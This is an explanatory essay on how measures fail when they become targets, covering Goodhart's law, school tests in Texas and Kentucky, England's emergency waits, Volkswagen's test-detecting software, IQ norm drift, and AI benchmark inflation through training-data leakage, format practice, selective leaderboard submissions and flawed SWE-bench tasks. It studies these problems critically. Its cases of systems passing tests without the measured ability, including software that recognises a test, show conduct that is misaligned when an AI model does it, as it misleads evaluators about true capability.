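The charge of moving the goalposts is strongest against critics who stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once they know how the machine does it. Every machine works by some method, and once people understand that method, it tends to look like mere calculation. Turing made the same point about brains in 1952. If understanding the mechanism is enough to rule out intelligence, no machine can ever qualify, and people will no longer qualify once neuroscientists fully explain the brain.

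The timing of their objections makes the critics look worse, because they seldom call a test worthless while machines are still failing it. For decades, people cited computers' failures as a sign that computers couldn't think, and anyone who counts a failure against a machine has to give it some credit for a success. This follows from probability theory. Before a test, a person's confidence that a machine can think must be an average of what it would be after a pass and after a fail, so if a fail would lower it, a pass must raise it.

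Passing a test need not greatly raise a critic's confidence that a machine has common sense. Suppose she starts at 10% and is sure that any machine with common sense would pass. If she thinks that only 5% of machines without it would pass, a pass should raise her confidence to 69%. If she then learns of a method that lets 80% of machines without common sense pass, the same pass should raise it from 10% to only 12%. In either case, a fail would have reduced it to zero. She can therefore take failures seriously for years and then be unimpressed by a pass, without inconsistency, as long as she has really learned something about how machines pass.

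Researchers who revise a threshold for this reason are right to do so, because they are correcting a mistake about the test. The construct they want to measure may stay the same. Davis and Morgenstern still wanted to measure common sense in 2022, as they had in 2010, but they gave up their own test. A critic who says that common sense never mattered and that real intelligence is writing great novels has changed the construct as well as the test.

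### Telling the two apart

Critics rarely announce that they are moving the goalposts, so an outsider needs some way to check. Three questions help:

- Did anyone name the weakness before a machine passed?
- Does the machine fail close variants of the task, which anyone with the intended ability could do?
- Would the new threshold exclude ordinary people?

If critics warned of a weakness before a machine passed the test, they didn't invent it to avoid an unwelcome result. This is the least reliable of the three checks, because someone has usually warned of almost everything, but a warning counts for more if it describes how a machine could pass without the ability being tested. Failure on close variants of the test is better evidence because it concerns the machine itself. The last check detects a double standard, because a threshold that most people would fail can't be a requirement for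 human intelligence.

As early as 1981, when chess programs had reached master level, The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence* cautioned against inferring from their wins that a computer "outthinks" its opponent. Davis wrote a year before Kasparov's defeat that the essential difference would remain even if a later program won. Hofstadter did not show the same foresight. In 1979 he thought only general intelligence could meet a threshold that a chess machine later met. He was right to change his mind, but his "so what?" came after the machine had succeeded, which is the behaviour that the AI effect describes.

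Deep Blue does badly on variants. Putting Davis's questions to it may be unfair, since it has no means of reading English, but changing a rule of chess avoids that problem. If bishops could also step one square sideways, a decent club player would need a few minutes to adjust. Deep Blue's engineers would probably have had to rebuild part of the machine, because its chips generated moves in hardware and its evaluation terms came from books about ordinary chess.

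Ordinary chess players can explain checkmate and cope with a new rule, so a definition of intelligence can require these abilities without excluding most people. The old threshold, beating the world champion, excluded almost everyone. Replacing chess with Go didn't improve the definition, for the same reason, but it was sensible for research because Go required new methods.

It is therefore fair to say that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov didn't show general intelligence. But this doesn't mean that people play chess without using their intelligence, or that Deep Blue achieved little.

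The warnings about Winograd schemas were more precise. In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would pass the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and that is roughly what happened. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the test's creators whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Others suggested making systems explain their answers, but the creators left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations.

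Variants of the Winograd test give more mixed results than variants of chess. The 2019 systems handled unpublished sentences of the same kind, as Deep Blue handled new games. But when a team led by Yanai Elazar tightened the scoring and changed the task and the training in 2021, scores dropped considerably. One way to tighten the scoring is to give credit only when a system gets both sentences in a twin pair right, which cuts the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. Kocijan and colleagues add that models that chose the right answer often couldn't identify the right explanation for it. This is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because people also resolve pronouns automatically and may struggle to say how.

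Kocijan and colleagues suggest replacing the schemas with broader tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Most adults can do these things. The researchers also complain that the old collection hardly covered knitting or farming. The third check is a reason for caution here, because plenty of sensible people know nothing about knitting. A test that covers all of common sense is fair only if its pass mark allows for gaps in any one person's knowledge.

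Given what researchers knew about the systems of 2019, it was therefore right to drop Levesque's threshold, but the case against those systems doesn't automatically extend to later ones. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% without special training on such sentences, and Kocijan and colleagues note that Elazar's analysis covered only systems that had received such training. Language models now routinely answer open questions about long documents and explain how they interpreted a pronoun. A critic who still denies that they have common sense needs to find close variants of the test sentences that current models fail, since Elazar recorded the failures of older systems.

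## How measures fail when they become targets: schools, hospitals, cars and IQ tests

Winograd schemas lost their value as a test of common sense mostly because their designers were wrong about how a machine could pass. A test can also lose its value because people set out to raise the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason AI benchmarks degrade quickly. Schools, hospitals and car makers have faced this problem for much longer, and outsiders have often been able to check their results by measuring the same thing another way.

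### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". He was discussing monetary policy. Suppose bank deposits have risen and fallen with spending for years, so the government tries to restrain spending by limiting deposits. If banks and savers move money into accounts that the limit doesn't cover, deposits grow slowly while spending carries on as before, and the two no longer move together. Radix's *Big data* quotes an interview for the book *Tickbox* in which Goodhart called his law "a throwaway line in a speech" and said he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

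The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says he was the first to do so. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. His examples include police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed. This practice made the figures less accurate and also harmed justice.

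Another of his examples comes from Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the test. They defended themselves by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. They would have been right if the test had been an operational definition of learning.

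The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities, and took the idea from Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects to get one. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but too strong. Goodhart said only that regularities *tend* to collapse, and a measure can become less accurate without becoming useless.

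### Four ways a score and an ability come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, someone pursues a goal through a proxy that is easier to measure, and the relationship between the two breaks down. For a test, the goal is ability and the proxy is the score.

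The regressional type needs nothing more than luck. Suppose that a score is the sum of ability, *A*, and luck, *E*, and that the two are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable. The best estimate of the ability of someone who scores *s* units above average is then

*s* × Var(*A*) / (Var(*A*) + Var(*E*)) = *s*/2

units above average. So a person whose score is 3 units above average probably has an ability about 1.5 units above average, and the other 1.5 is luck. Nobody has cheated and the test isn't biased, but people with very high scores have usually been lucky as well as able. If they all took another version of the test, their average would fall to about half as far above the mean. The same effect probably helps explain why so many of Baughan and Sexton's learners passed one driving test and failed another a few days later.

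Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid this effect, because every inexact measure contains some error. But it is fairly easy to allow for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests one can "just use Bayes", which here means halving the distance from the average. The top scorer is still the best person to pick, though she is probably not as good as her score implies.

That conclusion depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if large errors are common enough, pushing a measure very high can be harmful rather than merely useless. Suppose that one time in a thousand, a clerk mistakenly adds 10 units to someone's score. A score of 3 still predicts an ability of 1.5, because the clerk's mistake will hardly ever produce a 3. But a score of 10 is almost certainly a mistake, since ability and luck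 alone would produce one less than once in a billion tries. It therefore predicts only average ability, and an employer would do better to hire the person who scored 3.

In the extremal type, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. According to *Embedded Agency*, this type is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt.

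The causal type occurs when someone changes the score without changing the ability it is meant to measure. Tall players are better on average, but putting a team in platform shoes would not improve its play. This type of failure can occur even when the person responsible means well. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that if a teacher trains her pupils in general exam technique, their marks on two different tests will probably agree less than before. The training may leave the pupils no worse off, but it reduces the differences in technique that had helped the same pupils do well on both tests.

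In the adversarial type, other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to kill. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story to name a class of cases in which a reward gives people a reason to raise the number by any means they can find.

The types often occur together, and only some involve gaming, which requires someone to act on the score. Luck, for example, makes top scores misleading even if nobody has tried to raise them.

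### School tests in Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test called the TAAS to graduate from high school. The results also affected how the state judged schools and teachers, and sometimes what teachers earned. Scores rose so quickly that people talked of a "Texas miracle".

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples pupils across the United States. NAEP scores have no consequences for individual pupils or teachers, and trained administrators, not class teachers, give the test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test as a whole can cover much more of a subject.

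The researchers expressed gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, to compare tests with different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth graders, aged nine or ten, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national trend. The gap between black and white pupils also narrowed on the state test, but on NAEP it widened slightly and by 1998 was about twice as large as on the state test.

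Low effort can't easily explain why NAEP scores rose more slowly. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but they had no more reason to try in 1994 than in 1998. The two tests may also cover somewhat different skills, though Klein and colleagues question how different "reading" in Texas could be from reading elsewhere.

They found another odd result in 20 Texas schools, where about 2,000 fifth graders took the state test and, a few weeks later, three tests that the researchers had chosen. Tests usually agree better about schools than about pupils, because individual luck largely cancels out in a school's average. The researchers' written science test and their maths test followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.55 for pupils and 0.78 for schools (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But the correlation between their maths test and the state's fell from 0.46 for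 pupils to 0.02 for schools. The state's maths results agreed far better with its reading results, at 0.85.

Schools that differed mainly in how hard they drilled pupils for the state test might produce figures like these. Klein and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the schools all came from one part of Texas and may have been unusual. They say they don't know why results on the state test and NAEP diverged, but they consider test preparation a plausible reason. Texas released the questions after each test, and the new ones it wrote every year closely resembled the old ones.

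In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney made a similar comparison for older students. Between 1994 and 1997, the share who passed all three parts of the state's graduation test rose by 20%, while the share who passed all three parts of a college readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This is weaker evidence than the NAEP comparison, because the mix of students taking the college test may have changed.

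The gains on the Texas state test were probably part real and part inflated. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national increase, but the gains on the state test were larger. *RAND versus RAND*, in Education Next, describes a conflict in 2000 between two teams at the research organisation RAND. One praised Texas for its NAEP results, and the other, Klein's, questioned its state test. Both could be right, since Texas schools could have been improving while the state test exaggerated how fast.

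Daniel Koretz, a leading researcher on score inflation, explains in Education Week (2008) how scores can rise faster than learning even when a test matches the curriculum. He compares a test to an opinion poll because both use a small sample to estimate something much larger. This works well until people know what will be in the sample and have a reason to concentrate on it.

Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam covers the same 20 every year. A class that knows half the tested topics and half the untested ones will score 50% and know 50 topics. Its teacher then moves lessons from the 80 untested topics to the 20 tested ones, so the class knows 18 tested topics and 32 untested ones. It now scores 90% but still knows 50 topics. The teacher hasn't cheated or taught anything useless, but a parent who sees the results will think the class has learned almost twice as much.

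Kentucky's state test resembled NAEP, so scores on the two should have risen together. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped a little on NAEP, Koretz told Education Week. Kentucky educators surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge.

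Kentucky's average NAEP reading score later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Wise puts the standard error of the gain at 2.1 points, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of pupils excluded from the test, many of them because of disabilities, had also risen, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored, say, 40 points below average, leaving them out would have added about 2 points. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked this against similar pupils' results on the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

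*Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* blames score inflation on lax test security rather than high stakes, and argues that researchers have accepted the high-stakes explanation on thin evidence. It reasons that if high stakes were the cause, inflation should be greatest in the school years closest to a high-stakes exam. The Texas case can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the stakes were high and teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The explanations also overlap, since a teacher has little reason to exploit lax security if nothing depends on the result.

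Inflation on this scale doesn't seem inevitable. Since 2009, gains on American state tests have exceeded gains on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In Texas in the 1990s, the excess in fourth-grade reading was roughly two to three times as large.

Klein and colleagues recommend "audit testing", in which a state regularly gives a second, independent test to check the gains on the first. They also suggest using different tests to judge schools and to decide whether pupils graduate. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) adds that targets should be attainable and that officials should rely on several measures and on professional judgment. Matching tests more closely to the curriculum, which many states had counted on, is not enough by itself.

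### England's four-hour emergency target

In 2000 the British government promised that by the end of 2004, nobody in an English emergency department would wait more than four hours from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge. It later lowered the target to 98% of patients, and in 2010 to 95%. Hospitals that missed the target did badly in published ratings, and their managers could lose their jobs.

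The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament.

Some of the early improvement was staged. In 2003 officials assessed hospitals on a single week in March, and many departments brought in extra staff or cancelled planned operations for that week. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who study public management, collected examples like this in 2006, including patients who waited in ambulances outside a hospital until its staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering.

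In England, hospital records of when each patient left showed a tall spike in departures just before four hours and a sharp drop just after. The spike was especially tall for patients going to a ward. If staff had paid no attention to the clock, there would have been no reason for a sudden change at four hours.

A spike shows that staff responded to the target, but not whether patients benefited. A doctor might have treated someone in under four hours who would otherwise have waited five. She might also have sent a patient to a ward unnecessarily to stop the clock, or a clerk might have written down the wrong time.

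The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye tried to separate these effects. They used the parts of the graph far from four hours to estimate what it would have looked like without the target, and compared this with the actual graph. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment in the emergency department and admitted more people to hospital, so the target did distort medical decisions. But mortality among affected patients fell by 14%. The economists think shorter waits caused the fall, since the extra admissions don't seem to explain it.

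Their result is less certain than one from a randomised trial, because all English hospitals had the same target and the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. But it fits with work by Steven Kelman and John Friedman, who found a large improvement and no signs that hospitals had met the target by neglecting other patients or manipulating the figures. The stories of queueing ambulances may still be true, but this evidence suggests that they weren't the main reason waits fell.

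### What a pass mark adds

The four-hour target measured only whether patients left within four hours, so a wait of 20 minutes counted the same as one of 3 hours and 59 minutes, and a wait of 4 hours and a minute counted the same as one that lasted all night. If officials had judged hospitals on their average wait, every minute saved would have helped equally. Under the target, staff who wanted a better percentage had a reason to hurry a patient who had been there for three and a half hours, but gained nothing by hurrying one who had been there for five.

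The sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings found that teachers at a Texas primary school in the early 2000s sorted pupils into those expected to pass the state test, those who might pass with help, and those who probably wouldn't pass whatever anyone did. The middle group, known as "bubble kids", got most of the extra attention. In Chicago, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found that when the city began to hold schools to account for pass rates, pupils in the middle improved while those at the bottom gained little or nothing. A pupil who is far behind may work hard for a year and still not pass, which leaves the school's pass rate unchanged.

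Pass rates can also misrepresent how much a group has improved. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the pass mark is at the original average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 54%. If the pass mark is two standard deviations above that average, the same improvement raises the pass rate only from 2.3% to 2.9%. This is one reason Klein and colleagues used average scores instead of pass rates when they compared Texas with the country as a whole.

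A narrow pass also becomes weaker evidence of ability once teachers concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. Before that, someone who passes by one point is probably about as able as someone who fails by one point. Afterwards, teachers have coached many of the pupils who pass narrowly, and these pupils may know less of the rest of the subject than pupils with slightly lower marks. Someone who passes by 30 points is much less likely to owe the result to coaching.

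### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The limit for the diesel cars Volkswagen sold from 2009 was 0.07 grams per mile. To check compliance, a laboratory puts a car's driven wheels on rollers and runs it through a fixed pattern of speeds, so that every car gets the same test, and manufacturers know the pattern in advance.

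Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully when these signals matched a test and turned them down on the road. The laboratory accurately measured very low emissions during the test, but its readings no longer predicted what the car would emit anywhere else.

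Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 and reported it in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned them to test diesel cars on American roads because it expected the American versions to be cleaner than the European ones. They put measuring equipment in the boot of each car and drove the cars through cities, on motorways and up mountains. The two Volkswagens had both met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

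A third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most of the same roads. This showed that the equipment wasn't just reading too high and that a diesel car could meet the standard in ordinary driving. After more than a year of questions from regulators, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. About 480,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide had the software.

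This is the clearest case of the adversarial type. The regulators wanted clean air, the company wanted to sell diesel cars cheaply, and the fixed test let the company pass without making its cars clean. A stricter limit would not have changed emissions on the road as long as the software could recognise the test.

Carmakers can widen the gap between laboratory and road emissions without secret software. In Europe they could reduce a test car's fuel consumption by, for example, fitting specially chosen tyres, and much of this preparation was legal. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new cars in Europe emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Some of the fall in official emissions over those years therefore did not occur on the road.

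In 2017, European regulators added a road test that uses portable equipment like West Virginia's. The route and traffic vary, so the test is harder for software to detect.

Emission limits have nevertheless done a lot of good. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new American cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models. Volkswagen's cars were a serious exception, and investigators could expose them because the limit applied to a quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure on the road.

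### IQ scores and the death penalty

An IQ test can become misleading even if nobody tries to raise the scores. Psychologists give a new test to a large sample of people and set the average at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. These results are the test's norms, so a score of 100 means average for that sample in the year it was tested.

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed how much an IQ score depends on the year the test's norms were set. He gathered 73 studies, covering nearly 7,500 Americans, in which the same people had taken two tests with norms from different years. They usually scored higher on the test with the older norms. Because the same people took both tests, the simplest explanation was that the samples used to set the older norms had done worse. Flynn calculated that average performance had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade.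 Researchers later found similar gains, now called the Flynn effect, in many other countries.

This is measurement drift, a change over time in what the same score means. At 3 points a decade, norms that are 20 years old inflate a score by about 6 points. Someone who would get 100 on a new test gets about 106 on the old one, without having practised or become any cleverer.

Flynn doubted that people had become more intelligent at anything like this rate. By the same arithmetic, an average person from 1910 would score about 70 on norms from 2010, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, which most people in 1910 plainly didn't have. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. In 2004 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues found in several sets of results that the parts of the tests related to one another differently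 in different generations, so a higher total couldn't be read simply as more of the same ability. Suggested causes include schooling, smaller families and familiarity with abstract problems, none of which involves cheating.

An error of 6 points hardly matters for most purposes, but it can matter a great deal near a cut-off. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Courts usually look for an IQ of about 70 or below, along with serious difficulties in everyday life that began before adulthood. A defendant who would score 68 on current norms would score about 74 on 20-year-old norms.

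About 2.3% of people score below an IQ of 70 on up-to-date norms. If everyone's score is 6 points too high, only about 0.8% do, so nearly two-thirds of the people who should score below 70 don't. An average person's score also rises by 6 points, but no decision depends on whether it is 100 or 106.

Schools provide direct evidence that changing an IQ test's norms changes who gets a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci studied the records of nearly 9,000 American children assessed for special education. Children near the cut-off scored an average of 5.6 points lower when their school switched to a newly normed test, and were more likely to be diagnosed than similar children who took the old test again. A child's diagnosis, and perhaps a defendant's later eligibility for the death penalty, could therefore depend partly on when a school district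 bought new tests.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may not reject a claim of intellectual disability solely because a score is above 70, since every score has a margin of error. Florida had refused to consider other evidence of disability from a prisoner whose scores included a 71. The ruling makes the cutoff less rigid, but it addresses random error, which can raise or lower a score. Outdated norms raise nearly every score, so retesting a defendant with the same outdated test doesn't correct the inflation.

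The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends correcting scores for old norms. Some courts do this, but others refuse, partly because an average correction may be wrong for a particular person. The size of the correction is also uncertain. A 2014 review led by Lisa Trahan estimated that scores rose 2.3 points a decade across all its studies, but 2.9 on modern versions of the two main families of tests. In Norway, scores have fallen among men born since the mid-1970s. A defendant who scores 75 on norms 20 years old has a corrected score of 70.4 at the lower of Trahan's rates and 69.2 at the higher.

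## How AI benchmark scores rise without the ability they are meant to show

A developer can raise an AI system's benchmark score in several ways, sometimes by accident, without improving the ability behind it. Researchers can often detect this by measuring the same ability another way and checking whether the gain remains, as Klein and colleagues did with the Texas school tests.

### Test questions in the training data

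The internet text that developers use to train language models includes the questions and answers of many benchmarks. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, named GSM1k, and kept them private so that models couldn't train on them.

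The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

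Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. Even models with inflated scores could do a good deal of maths. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

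*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap like this doesn't prove memorisation. The new problems may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or a model may have adapted to the typical wording of GSM8K without seeing the test questions. The trials with people make the first explanation less likely, though a problem's difficulty can differ between people and models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes went on to write the next questions in the same test, in the right order and with the official answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

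The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model wrote out all of it, including the official answer. ERNIE did so for 96% of the questions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, from another Chinese company, did so for 9% and 1%.

They then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four. The new figure is closer to a lower limit on its ability than an estimate, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but only the 20% of problems that hadn't leaked could still count towards it. ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE can do most grade-school maths unaided, or it had memorised more problems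 than it wrote out. Testing it on a fresh set like GSM1k could show which explanation is right.

Models trained as assistants are less likely to recite a test unprompted, so researchers may hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three guessed the missing part correctly much less often in newly generated problems than in existing benchmarks. This suggests that leading models still remember some published questions, though it doesn't show how many points this adds to their scores.

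Researchers can also alter a test instead of replacing it. The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 original programming tasks with no published solutions for a model to find (Shi, *DeepSWE*, 2026). Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original and 62.5% on the altered version, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

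The researchers take these drops as a sign that developers had tuned the models to the familiar tasks. That may be right, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, which would explain why the scores of two models from different companies fell by similar amounts. A trial with human programmers, like the one for GSM1k, would help show whether the changed tasks are harder.

### Practice with the format

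A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They say it "is not a malpractice", unlike training on the test questions, but argue it makes comparisons between models misleading.

MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering subjects from law to physics. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It should score 60% plus a quarter of the other 40%, which makes 70%. But suppose it has seen few multiple-choice questions, and on a third of them it muddles the letters and in effect picks at random. Its score is then

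⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 25% = 55%.

Practice on other multiple-choice questions could raise its score by 15 points without teaching it any law or physics.

On MMLU, newer models seemed to get more out of the same amount of computing power than older ones. To adjust for differences in how much the models had already practiced the task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave them all the same training on it before testing them, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. In the original scores, models also seemed to do well on MMLU only once they were very large, but after the adjustment, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller size.

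Whether this practice is gaming depends on how accurately the unpractised score measured the model's knowledge. In the example, 55% understated what the model knew, and 70% is the more accurate result. But if one model scores 70% after practice and another scores 55% without it, the difference doesn't show that the first knows more law. Giving both models the same practice makes the comparison fair and takes less work than writing a new exam.

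### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer who collects many scores and publishes only the highest will usually publish one raised by luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

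Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

Suppose all 27 were equally good, and each measured score was the true level plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Any one version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

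1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 47%,

and on average the best of them scores about 2σ above its true level. Singh and colleagues reported error margins of roughly ±21 points for one of their own models. If these are 95% margins, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 would appear about 21 points better than it is. It would seem to win 53% of contests against a model that was really its equal.

To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or teams between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

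Arena's *Our response* objects that the margins for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but noise alone can raise a company's published score if the company can choose which score to publish. The more important disagreement is over the size of the effect. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested gains of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though another passage gives about 100 points from 10. Arena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

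Arena's figure of 11 points is compatible with the calculation above. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25σ too high, so 11 points implies a σ of about 5, half the value for Cohere's model. Halving σ takes about four times as many votes, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points is hard to get from luck alone. It would require versions that differed in quality, and choosing the best of those would also improve the product.

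The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was also not the one people could download. Meta had submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When Arena later tested the public version, it came 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but Arena said the company should have made clearer that it was a customised model. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. The drop in rank is far too large to be explained by luck across 27 draws, and it came to light only because Arena tested the public version.

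Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result may not apply to votes by people. Even so, this narrow improvement looks much like the effect of format practice on MMLU.

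### Broken questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI systems could do a programmer's work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug reported in a public software project. The system gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) says the company abandoned the benchmark because many of the tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers.

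OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had put the error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

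Faulty tests can reward a model for having seen the answer, although they should otherwise lower scores. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the fault report. A programmer who repairs the fault correctly but gives the function another name will fail, whereas a model that has memorized the original repair may pass. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one of them showed recall of a later release of the software, which had added the setting the tests required.

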